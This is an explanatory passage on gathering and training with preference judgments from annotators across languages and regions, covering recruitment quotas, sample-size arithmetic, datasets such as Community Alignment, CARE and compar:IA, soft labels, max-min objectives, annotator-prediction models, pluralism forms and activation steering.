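A developer should recruit annotators by region as well as by language. Xu and colleagues, whose 2025 position paper argues for preserving legitimate disagreement, recommend recruiting as if for an opinion survey, by defining the population, setting quotas for groups within it, and looking for participants through several channels. A Spanish pool might have quotas for Mexico, Spain and Argentina. If recruiters can't fill the quotas, a record of each annotator's region lets anyone using the data correct the imbalance later. For example, if Mexicans make up 20% of the pool but 40% of the model's expected users, each Mexican judgment can be given double weight and all others a weight of 0.75.

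The prompts should include both translated questions, which allow comparisons between languages, and questions that people in each place wrote themselves. A fully translated set leaves out questions that English speakers wouldn't think to ask. For *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) collected 522 prompts from native Indonesian speakers, who wrote many from scratch and adapted others from teaching materials, articles and websites.

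Several people in each language should then judge the same answers. In the Indonesian project, two independent groups rated five answers to each prompt and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97 for relevance and 0.86 for fluency. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that they had few annotators from a narrow range of backgrounds, so the groups may have agreed partly because they were alike.

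The form should ask which answer is better, with "no difference" as an option, and separately whether each answer is acceptable. Otherwise a tie between two good answers looks the same as a tie between two bad ones. Xu and colleagues point out that ties also differ from disagreement. If five people all score a pair at 0, they are all indifferent, but scores of 3, 3, 0, −3 and −3 have the same average and show disagreement. Xu and colleagues also recommend mixing comparisons with ratings and written comments, because comparisons alone tend to favour assertive answers.

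### One judgment as a record

The invented record below holds one person's judgment of one pair of answers to the tipping question, this time in Spanish.

| Field | Example | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0412 | Finding all judgments of the same prompt and answers |
| Prompt | Should I leave a tip at a restaurant? (in Spanish) | Checking the wording |
| Origin of prompt | Translated from English | Comparing translated and local prompts |
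| Answer A | Yes, about 10 to 15% | Building a preference pair |
| Answer B | Only if you feel like it | Building a preference pair |
| Annotator | M-27 | Spotting people who contradict themselves |
| Language and region | Spanish, southern Mexico | Counting votes by place |
| Better answer | A | Majority votes and other rules |
| Acceptable answers | A only | Keeping several good answers |
| Knew the answer without looking it up | Yes | Separating knowledge from guesses |
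| Reason | "Waiters here depend on tips." | Finding the cause of a conflict |
| Instruction version | 3 | Checking whether a new definition changed the votes |
| Repeat of an earlier judgment | No | Measuring reliability |

Suppose an annotator in Madrid prefers B for the same item. The two votes alone are a tie, but a user who can also see each annotator's region and reasons can tell that both are probably right about their own country, and can write two prompts that name the place. Someone who prefers a majority vote can still count all the Spanish judgments together, and someone who prefers an English standard can use only the judgments of the English version.

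### How many people should judge each item

If a share $p$ of a group prefers answer A, and $n$ randomly chosen members judge the item, the share in the sample will differ from $p$ by chance. The standard error gives the typical size of that difference:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

It is largest when the group is evenly split ($p = 0.5$). The table also shows how often a sample from an evenly split group would show a majority of 80% or more, and how often a sample would include nobody who holds a view shared by 10% of the group.

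| Raters | Standard error at an even split | Even split looks like 80% or more | Sample misses a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 38% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 11% | 35% |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.1% | 4% |

Five raters can sometimes show that a question is contested, but they are too few to estimate how a language community divides on it. Comparing two languages is harder because chance affects both samples. Even with thirty raters per language, the shares giving a particular answer must differ by about 25 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

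Collecting 30 judgments per item for 1,000 items in each of six languages would take 180,000 judgments and cost $90,000 at $0.50 each, compared with $15,000 for five per item. A compromise is to collect five judgments on every item and 25 more on 100 items per language, for a total of 45,000. The developer should choose some of those 100 items at random, because one in 16 evenly split questions will get a unanimous vote from the first five raters and would otherwise be missed. For items chosen because the first five raters disagreed, only the 25 new judgments give a fair estimate of the split.

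A developer who needs only an average over a topic can use fewer raters per item, but not fewer people overall. Five people who each judge 200 questions about family life produce 1,000 judgments, but these reflect only five people's opinions. A hundred people who each judge ten questions would represent the group much better for the same price.

The formula also assumes a random sample. Thirty students from one university in Seoul would give a standard error of 0.09 for students like them, but adding more students would not show what retired farmers think.

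### What 15,000 people preferred

Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, comes closest to this procedure. Before collecting it, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) surveyed 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. (This team is separate from the Zhang teams behind *Diverging Preferences* and *CM-Align*.) The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. Participants answered in English, French, Italian or Portuguese, and in India half used Hindi and half English.

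Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose one of four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B. The other three differed along one dimension of values, usually one of two that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in worldwide surveys. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

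In all five countries, people's choices were spread widely around a balanced midpoint. The two dimensions explained little of the variation between countries, so most of the disagreement was among people in the same country. A developer who took one answer as "the Indian view" would misrepresent many Indians.

The team also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and their range covered the preferences of only 41% of participants. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted the other way in Hindi.

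Chance could account for part of the spread among people. If the two dimensions were equally common, each participant saw about seven prompts on each. If someone picked at random among the three varied answers, their average score would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, so the 41% may understate how many people were content with what models usually write. Neither point explains why the models all lean the same way.

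### Giving annotators something to disagree about

Annotators can disagree only about the answers they see. Developers usually get these answers by sampling a model several times, and the results tend to be alike. When researchers gave GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, every reply began "Of course!" and asked about the user's thoughts or the task. If someone writes that they are grieving and all four candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator cannot express a preference for a spiritual one, and hiring more annotators won't help.

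Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four answers at once and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely. On average across models, ordinary sampling produced a set of four with at least one traditional answer for 15% of the prompts and at least one survival answer for 30%. Negatively correlated sampling raised these shares to 60% and 53%.

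To find out whether this affects training, they built three datasets from PRISM's prompts, with candidate answers from different sources. GPT-4o chose whichever answer better expressed a given value. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, after DPO training on those choices, expressed the value more strongly than the original model. A score of 50% means no change.

| Value | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, varied answers |
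|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Varied answers from one model were more useful than ordinary answers from 21 models. The team reports improvements for every method and value, but its results show the 8B model doing worse with varied answers on survival values when it was given ten examples in its prompt instead of being trained. It scored 42.8% with the varied answers and 49.4% with the answers from 21 models.

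GPT-4o labelled the data and judged the results, which makes the comparison between datasets fair but doesn't show that a model can learn the preferences of actual people in Brazil or India. The team notes that its positive evidence covers only two dimensions of values. A developer in another country would need local readers to check the varied answers, since a model's attempt at a traditional Indian view could be a caricature.

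### The Community Alignment dataset

The published dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of them are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four answers and often continued the conversation for up to four turns. They also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

Zhang and colleagues call it the first preference dataset in which several annotators judged the same prompt. MultiPref already had four annotators per comparison and HelpSteer3-Preference had three to five, but ten or more annotators show much more clearly how opinions divide.

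The team told annotators to use only their own opinions and to ignore what the company or other people might value. Many projects instead give annotators a shared set of criteria. To remove careless annotators, the team included test items with one relevant answer and three absurd ones, such as a cruise booking in reply to a request for a school essay. Anyone who fails these items wasn't paying attention, whereas a filter based on agreement among annotators would also remove people with unusual views.

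Llama generated the 1,146 shared prompts in English, and professional translators put them into the other languages. The team told Llama to avoid politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. Annotators could raise religion or politics in prompts of their own, but these don't have the same planned overlap between annotators. The dataset therefore has the most judgments per item on everyday requests and the fewest on the topics where communities are most likely to disagree.

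The developers also had trouble recruiting a representative pool. Men made up 69% of the Indian annotators, and many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. A second round of recruitment and a selection algorithm produced subsets of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, though not by education. As in HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators had to write any explanations in English, so the Hindi judgments include none from people who speak only Hindi.

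Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If a careful judgment takes two minutes, the 180,000 judgments in the earlier example would cost between $168,000 and $540,000 at these rates. An estimate of $0.50 per judgment is therefore probably too low for this kind of work.

### Native experts and public votes

Two other projects gather preferences outside English in very different ways. For *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), a few native speakers judged answers about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where anyone can compare two models.

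| Dataset | People who judge one item | What the collectors know about them | Where disagreement can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | One | Background details | Between groups' average scores |
| Community Alignment | At least ten on 2,582 prompts | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics | Within and between countries, on everyday requests |
| CARE | Usually one, more on a sample | Native language and culture | Between a few individuals, on the sample |
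| compar:IA | Usually one | Almost nothing | Not on a single item |

CARE has 3,490 questions and about 31,700 answers, which annotators ranked and scored from 1 to 10 for cultural fit. Part of the collection comes from existing datasets. Native speakers who had studied abroad wrote another 646 questions after searching social media for posts about culture shock. Such posts are a clever source of local prompts because people often notice their own customs only after leaving home.

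Preferences from such a small dataset can improve a model. After DPO training on CARE, Llama 3.1 8B's score on Chinese questions rose from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 10, while training on the Chinese part of HelpSteer3 lowered it to 3.3. In Arabic, though, a translated general dataset raised the same model's score as much as CARE did. GPT-4o gave these scores by comparing each answer with a human reference, so they measure an answer's closeness to that reference rather than how many local people would approve of it.

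CARE provides little evidence about disagreement. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators made the main judgments, and nine more people each judged a sample of 75 questions. Agreement was high, with an alpha between 0.84 and 0.92. But the answers came from nine models that ranged from small to very capable, and people who can easily agree that a factual blunder is worse than a good answer might not agree on which of two good answers is better.

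Only two annotators produced the Arabic scores, and one other person checked a sample, so a model trained on the annotators' preferences may present one country's customs as those of the Arab world. A developer who can afford only two annotators should at least record where they come from and name the dataset after those places rather than after the language.

Native speakers also don't know everything about their own culture. They said they knew the answers without looking them up for 90% to 100% of questions about everyday common sense, but for only 20% of questions about Arabic language and proverbs and 17% of questions about Japanese places, people and other named things. Online sources can help with some of these gaps. Google results scored 7.2 out of 10 on the Arabic language questions but only 2.3 on Arab social norms, which locals knew perfectly. When the budget is limited, local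 annotators are therefore most valuable for questions about manners and daily life.

The compar:IA website, open since October 2024, reaches far more people. Visitors type any prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. By February 2026, they had entered over 600,000 prompts and cast over 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. Nobody pays them or gives them a task, so the prompts are good evidence of what French speakers ask. But the visitors aren't a random sample, because they choose to take part and many come through schools.

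The site requires no account and collects no details about age, occupation or region, so a vote from Lyon looks the same as one from Dakar, and a returning visitor looks like a new one. Most visitors also write their own prompts, so two people rarely judge the same answers. Researchers can use the votes to rank models by overall popularity, but not to see how French speakers divide on a question. Termignon and colleagues are considering optional questions about visitors, which would help compare groups. To reveal disagreement on single items, the site would also have to show some stored pairs of answers to many visitors.

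Licences can also limit how such data is used. The French datasets are public, but the answers from proprietary models and some open ones may be used only for analysis, not for training. A developer who collects preferences for training should check each model's terms before asking anyone to judge its answers.

### Publishing labels without exposing people

Xu and colleagues call on developers to release every annotator's label. Outsiders could then tell ties from disagreement, investigate why people disagreed, and see what a different rule for combining labels would have produced. The practice is spreading slowly. HelpSteer2's developers first published only average scores, but according to Xu and colleagues, they later added the individual ones.

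Publishing individual judgments can reveal who gave them, and the risk is greater in smaller language communities. Suppose a developer recruits 40 Romansh speakers and publishes each person's judgments with their district, age group and gender. With five districts, four age groups and two genders, there are 40 possible combinations. If all are equally likely, about 15 of the 40 people will have a combination that no one else has. A neighbour who knows that one of them took part could then find everything that person said about religion or politics. Removing names doesn't prevent this, and publishing people's written reasons makes them easier to identify.

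The French project also has to deal with personal information in the conversations themselves. A language model screens each conversation before publication, and if it finds personal data, the project withholds the whole conversation and its votes, which removes about 5% of conversations. The project doesn't black out individual words, because the rest of the text might still identify someone. The same filter wouldn't protect the Romansh annotators, because their combination of district, age and gender identifies them even if they write nothing personal.

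For a small community, a developer can publish the number of votes for each option and keep the individual records for researchers who agree to protect them. Broader categories, such as two age groups instead of four, also help. Both steps lose information, since vote counts don't show whether the same few people dissent every time, and merging districts may hide a difference between dialects. The developer should explain these choices to annotators before they take part, because nobody can reliably withdraw a public dataset once others have copied it.

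Xu and colleagues recognise that some situations require a single decision. They suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling but also record dissenting opinions. A preference dataset could similarly store the final label with the vote count, the rule used to choose the label and the dissenters' reasons. If the developer later learns that most of the dissenters came from one region, it can use this record to reconsider the label.

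## Training a model on more than one judgment

Separate judgments affect a model only if the developer trains on them. There are several ways to do this, and they can give opposite results from the same votes.

### One set of votes under five rules

In the annotator pool from the section on majority votes, 65% of English speakers, 40% of Hindi speakers and 10% of Swahili speakers preferred answer A to answer B. English speakers made up 70% of the pool, Hindi speakers 20% and Swahili speakers 10%.

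| Rule | Result | Share of the pool that preferred it | Lowest support in any language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | 54.5% | 10% (Swahili) |
| Soft label | Trains towards a 54.5% preference for A | – | – |
| Equal language weights | B | 45.5% | 35% (English) |
| Max-min | B | 45.5% | 35% (English) |
| Separate standards | A in English, B in Hindi and Swahili | 66.5% | 60% (Hindi) |

With equal language weights, A's average support is 38.3%, so B wins. To apply this rule in training, a developer multiplies the loss on each English record by 0.48, on each Hindi record by 1.67 and on each Swahili record by 3.33, which gives each language the same total influence.

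A max-min rule picks the answer whose lowest support in any group is highest. A's lowest support is 10% and B's is 35%, so B wins again.

Separate standards do best in both columns. Each language gets its most popular answer, so no rule that gives everyone the same answer can do better for any language. But separate standards can be used only when the right answer may differ between languages, and a third of the pool still gets the answer it rejected.

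Separate standards for each language don't contradict each other in the data, but the model may still fail to apply them separately, because training on English comparisons also changes its answers in other languages. When there are seven English records for every Swahili one, a developer should test whether the trained model still follows the Swahili preference.

### Soft labels

A soft label is a training target that records the share of annotators behind each answer instead of one winner. If a share $s$ preferred A, and the reward model gives A a probability $P$ of beating B, the loss is

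$$L = -s \log P - (1-s) \log (1-P)$$

With an ordinary label, $s$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows. With $s$ at 0.545, the loss is lowest when $P$ is also 0.545, which corresponds to a lead of 0.18 points. A larger lead raises the loss, so the model learns to score A only slightly higher.

Training on soft labels gives, on average, the same loss as entering every vote as a separate record. Soft labels therefore have the same weakness, which is that the ranking can depend on which other answers are in the data. To keep the differences between languages, the developer has to store 0.65, 0.40 and 0.10 separately, each with the prompts in its own language.

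DPO can use soft labels too, but they control how far the model moves from its starting point, not how often it gives each answer. With β at 0.5, the best fit to a 54.5% label for A multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.43. A model that wrote A nine times as often as B before training would write A about 13 times as often afterwards, although nearly half the annotators preferred B.

Soft labels are probably most useful for preventing overconfidence. Xu and Jurgens describe work by Fornaciari and colleagues, who trained models on both vote shares and the usual single labels to prevent it. Training on vote shares prevented overconfidence in the hate-speech experiment described earlier.

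### Protecting the group that fares worst

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward model when people's preferences differ. Their alternative uses several reward models, each fitted to people with similar preferences. The language model then trains to raise whichever group's average score is lowest. With $r_k$ as the reward model for group $k$, and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, the objective is

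$$\max_{p} \left( \min_{k} \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right] \right)$$

The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The team finds them with expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which reward model best explains which judgments and refitting the reward models. The team reports that the method works with GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, both small models by current standards.

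Scores are hard to compare across groups because a Bradley-Terry model fixes only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding the same number to both scores changes none of the model's predictions. The table applies two equally valid conventions to the example.

| Convention | A's score in English, Hindi, Swahili | B's score in English, Hindi, Swahili | Max-min winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B scores zero in every group | 0.62, −0.41, −2.20 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
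| A scores zero in every group | 0, 0, 0 | −0.62, 0.41, 2.20 | A |

The votes are identical in both rows, so the winner depends only on where zero is set, which is arbitrary. Centring each group's scores on zero is a more neutral convention and makes B the winner here, but the developer still has to choose it.

A language model can also vary its answers. If it gave A half the time and B half the time, everyone would get their preferred answer half the time, and the lowest support would rise from 35% to 50%. A max-min rule applied to these shares produces this even split whenever there are two answers and some groups mostly prefer one while others mostly prefer the other. The split is fair in one sense, but few people would want a question about their medication answered at random.

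### Predicting each annotator

A developer can put off the choice of weights by training a model to predict how each annotator would judge a new text. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran took this approach in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022). One shared part of their model reads the text, and each annotator has a separate output. If annotator $j$ gave text $x_i$ the label $y_{ij}$, training minimizes

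$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\, p_j(x_i)\big)$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of annotators who judged the text, $p_j$ is the output for annotator $j$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The sum covers only recorded judgments, so nobody has to judge every text. According to Xu and Jurgens, such models preserve uncertainty that matches people's disagreement.

Giving each annotator a separate output becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead represents each annotator as a list of numbers and combines those numbers with the text and the annotator's background. The developer then chooses the jurors, and the model predicts how each would vote.

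In the example, a jury of eight English speakers, three Hindi speakers and one Swahili speaker would give A an expected 6.5 of the 12 votes. A jury with four speakers of each language would give it 4.6. The method makes clear whose votes count, but the developer still decides the result by choosing the jury.

### Grouping annotators by agreement

Jury learning requires details such as race, education, politics and religion, as Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Majority Voting*. Many datasets identify annotators only by a number, so the team grouped people by how they had voted:

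1. For each pair of annotators, measure how often they agree on the texts that both labelled.
2. Put annotators who tend to agree in the same cluster. There are usually three clusters, to match the smallest number of people who judged any text.
3. Take the majority label within each cluster.
4. Train models to predict each cluster's label for new texts, and let these predictions vote.

The experiments used 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, with labels for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. The table shows the average macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. The last two columns show results from using one model for all clusters, with either a single output layer (multi-label) or one for each cluster (multitask).

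| Task | Majority labels | One model per cluster | Multi-label | Multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 50.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 |
| Emotion | 45.1 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Hate speech | 61.2 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.9 |

Failed training runs probably account for many of these gains. In four of the 12 sentiment datasets, the model trained on majority labels scored within 0.2 points of what it would get by giving every text the most common label. Two of the clustering runs seem to have failed in the same way. In the six sentiment datasets without such a failure, the clustering methods had no advantage, averaging between 46.0 and 48.7 compared with 49.2 for majority labels.

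The hate-speech result is stronger. Training on majority labels seems to have failed on two of those 13 datasets, English and Zulu, but even without those two datasets the multitask version still scores higher, at 72.5 to 66.1.

Clustering explains only some of this, because it has no effect where the same three people judged every text and each forms a cluster of one. In the 15 datasets with enough annotators to group, one model per cluster averaged 61.4, compared with 51.8 for one model per annotator and 52.7 for majority labels. Belay and colleagues attribute the weak results for individual annotators partly to uneven workloads. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one person labelled 7,982 texts and another labelled 676.

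The study can't show that the method preserves minority views, because it scores the method against the original majority label. Suppose five people judge a post. Three from one cluster call it hateful, and one from each of the other two clusters calls it normal. The majority label is "hateful", but giving each cluster one vote produces "normal", which the study would count as a mistake. The clusters also may not reflect culture, since annotators who misunderstood an instruction in the same way also agree with each other.

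### Which annotators these models predict well

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models work equally well for everyone. They trained 15 algorithms on some of the ratings in 46 English datasets and measured how far the predictions were from the ratings they had held back. For each annotator, they also calculated how often other people had rated the same texts differently.

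The algorithms did worse for people who often disagreed with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), where 1 is the square of the full rating range. On a 100-point scale, this increase would turn a typical error of 25 points into one of about 30. No single family of algorithms was responsible for the pattern.

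A developer who adopts these models to represent dissenters therefore gets the least accurate predictions for those people. It isn't clear why, since people with consistent but unusual views and people who click at random both disagree with others, and the study's measure doesn't separate them. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators could write stronger guidelines to increase agreement. Clearer wording would help where annotators misunderstood the task, but a guideline that tells people which opinion to hold would remove the disagreement the models are supposed to capture.

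In the newer study, the number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with Belay and colleagues' explanation for their weak individual models. The two may be compatible, because a model trained on only one person's labels needs many of them, whereas most of the algorithms in the newer study can also learn from other annotators. However, the newer study is correlational and didn't test the effect of removing someone's ratings.

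### What the user should see

Predicting that people disagree doesn't settle what to tell a user. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of pluralism:

- **Overton pluralism:** The model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** The model answers from a perspective that the user or developer has specified.
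- **Distributional pluralism:** The model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

Suppose someone asks whether to move their elderly father into a care home, and 60% of the chosen population would keep him at home.

| Form | Sample reply | What the developer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | "Many families see caring for a parent at home as a duty. Others prefer a care home because it has trained staff, or because they can't manage alone. Some let the parent decide." | Which answers are reasonable |
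| Steerable, for a user who says their faith requires them to care for their parents | "Keep him with you, and ask relatives and people in your congregation to share the work." | Which perspectives users may request |
| Distributional | "Keep him at home." (In 40% of conversations, the reply recommends a care home instead.) | Which population to match |

The distributional form suits simulated surveys better than personal advice. Each user sees only one reply and can't tell that others get the opposite one. Varying the answer also satisfies fewer people than always giving the most popular one. If 10% of Swahili speakers prefer A and 90% prefer B, a model that picks between them at random in those proportions would give 82% of speakers the answer they prefer. Always giving B would satisfy 90%.

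For advice, the Overton form seems safest when the model knows nothing about the user, and the steerable form seems safest when the user has stated a perspective. The Overton form is a poor fit for questions that need a short answer, such as whether a comment breaks a website's rules.

Training methods exist for each form. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists systems that generate several perspectives and combine them, which suit the Overton form, and personalized reward models, which suit the steerable form. An earlier Overton system, Modular Pluralism, needs a separate model for each community and another to summarize those models' answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several perspectives directly. This could help in languages such as Twi, where a developer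 may find no community model.

### Restoring local answers inside the model

Han and colleagues showed that consistency training can weaken a model's local knowledge. They also tried to restore that knowledge without retraining, by changing the model's internal activity while it answers.

To do this, they calculated two vectors. For the local vector, they compared the model's activity on questions that named a place, such as "in Greece", with its activity on the same questions without the place. For the English vector, they compared English questions with their translations. If $h_l$ is the activity in layer $l$ and $v_l$ is the vector for that layer, steering replaces the activity with

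$$\tilde{h}_l = h_l + \gamma v_l$$

The constant γ controls the strength, and the team set it to 2. They added the English vector at layer 20 of the model's 48 layers, where it helped most with shared facts, and the local vector at layer 28, where it helped most with local questions.

| Earlier training | Shared knowledge, before → after steering | Local knowledge, before → after steering |
|---|---|---|
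| None | 58.9% → 59.4% | 47.6% → 55.4% |
| Translated conversations | 59.7% → 60.1% | 46.9% → 54.4% |
| CLO | 60.8% → 61.0% | 44.3% → 50.9% |

CLO training lowered the model's local knowledge score by 3.4 points, and steering then raised it by 6.7, putting it above the original model's score without steering. But steering helped the original model even more, so the gap between the two grew from 3.4 to 4.5 points. Steering therefore doesn't remove the trade-off, and Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently removes some local knowledge.

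The local vector produced nearly all of the improvement. Used alone, it raised the original model's local accuracy to 55.3% at layer 28, but only to 48.7% at layer 20. The steered original model kept some of its English bias, choosing an answer associated with the US or the UK 30.2% of the time when a question offered one.

The local vector imitates the effect of naming a place, so a developer who knows the user's country can name it in the prompt instead. Steering is more useful when the model has to infer the country from the language, but the answer may then reflect the customs of the wrong place.

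C-3PO's soft-consensus variant is a more limited fix applied during training. Resck and colleagues used it to recover most of what Llama had lost. It still trains every language toward a single target, so it reduces the harm of using one standard but doesn't preserve multiple standards.

### When language is the wrong group

Setting a separate standard for each language assumes that people who share a language also share a judgment. Grouping people by country is often no better. Resck and colleagues use countries to stand for cultures and call this practice common but reductive.

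In the example, 40% of Hindi speakers prefer A. The figure could be 40% in every region, or 70% in one region and 10% in another of the same size. In the second case, B is the wrong standard for most people in the first region, and only data on where annotators live would show this.

Smaller groups don't fully solve this. The survey of 15,000 people in five countries found that most disagreement was among people in the same country. Xu and Jurgens cite research that found only limited gains from adding annotators' demographic details to a model. For tasks with little social content, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings, these details don't consistently explain how people answer.

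This is a reason for developers to let users correct the model's assumption rather than return to a single standard, which would ignore differences within languages as well as between them. If a user in Madrid states a view that is common in Manila, the model should give that view more weight than the language of the conversation.

### When a group is too small to measure

Dividing annotators more finely leaves fewer people in each group, and small samples give unreliable estimates. A max-min rule is especially sensitive to this error because it acts on the lowest estimate. Suppose three groups are each evenly split on an item, and ten people from each group judge it. The lowest measured share will average about 37%. With ten such groups, it will average about 26%. The rule would then protect a group that seems badly served only because of chance.

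One remedy is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Paun and colleagues, who found that it gave the best balance between capturing individual differences and making reliable predictions. In a simple version, if a share $s$ of $n$ people in a group prefers A and the overall share is $\bar{s}$, the adjusted estimate is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{n s + m \bar{s}}{n + m}$$

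The constant $m$ has the effect of adding $m$ imaginary voters who hold the average view. If one of ten Swahili speakers prefers A and $m$ is 10, the estimate rises from 10% to 32%, and B still wins in Swahili. If $m$ is 100, the estimate rises to 50.5% and A wins.

Partial pooling thus moves the estimates for the smallest groups furthest towards the majority. This is sensible when those groups' differences are mostly noise, but it can erase a real difference. Collecting more judgments from those groups is better if the developer can afford it.

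### When everyone needs the same rule

Some answers, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, are dangerous no matter who asks. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) defends pluralism but argues that it must have limits and that a system shouldn't act on every preference people express.

Language is a particularly bad basis for exceptions to serious safety rules, because anyone can use a translator to write in any language. The strictest standard should therefore apply in every language.

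A rule shared across languages can also protect minorities within a group. Suppose 90% of annotators in one language prefer a reply that insults a local religious minority. A separate standard for that language would favor the insulting reply, and a max-min rule would prevent this only if the developer had counted the minority as its own group.

This argument is weaker for disputed cases such as offensive jokes. A single strict rule would remove speech that many communities accept, while a permissive one would expose others to speech they consider hateful. A developer could set a short list of prohibitions that hold everywhere and allow different standards for the rest, but annotators in some countries will disagree with what is on the list.

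### Choosing the groups decides the answer

In the example, B won when each language had equal weight. Suppose the developer divides the English speakers into American, British, Canadian and Australian groups, each with 65% support for A. With six equally weighted groups, A's average rises to 51.7% and A wins, although nobody has changed their vote.

The max-min result stays the same under that division, but it can change under others. Suppose half the pool is under 40 and half is over 40, and that 75% of the younger people and 34% of the older people prefer A. Overall support for A is still 54.5%. When people are grouped by age, A's lowest support is 34% and B's is 25%, so the max-min rule picks A, although it picked B when they were grouped by language.

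A decision about groups or weights is therefore a resolution rule, even if the developer makes it before looking at any votes. Clustering requires such a decision because someone has to choose the number of clusters and how to measure agreement. Separate standards also require one, because the result depends on whether, for example, Mexico and Spain share a standard.

A developer can reduce the risk of choosing groups to suit a preferred answer by defining the groups before collecting votes and publishing the reasons for the choice. Recalculating the results with other plausible groups and weights also helps. If an item's winning answer stays the same, the item needs little further discussion. If the winning answer changes, people from the affected communities should help decide which grouping to use or whether the model should present both answers.
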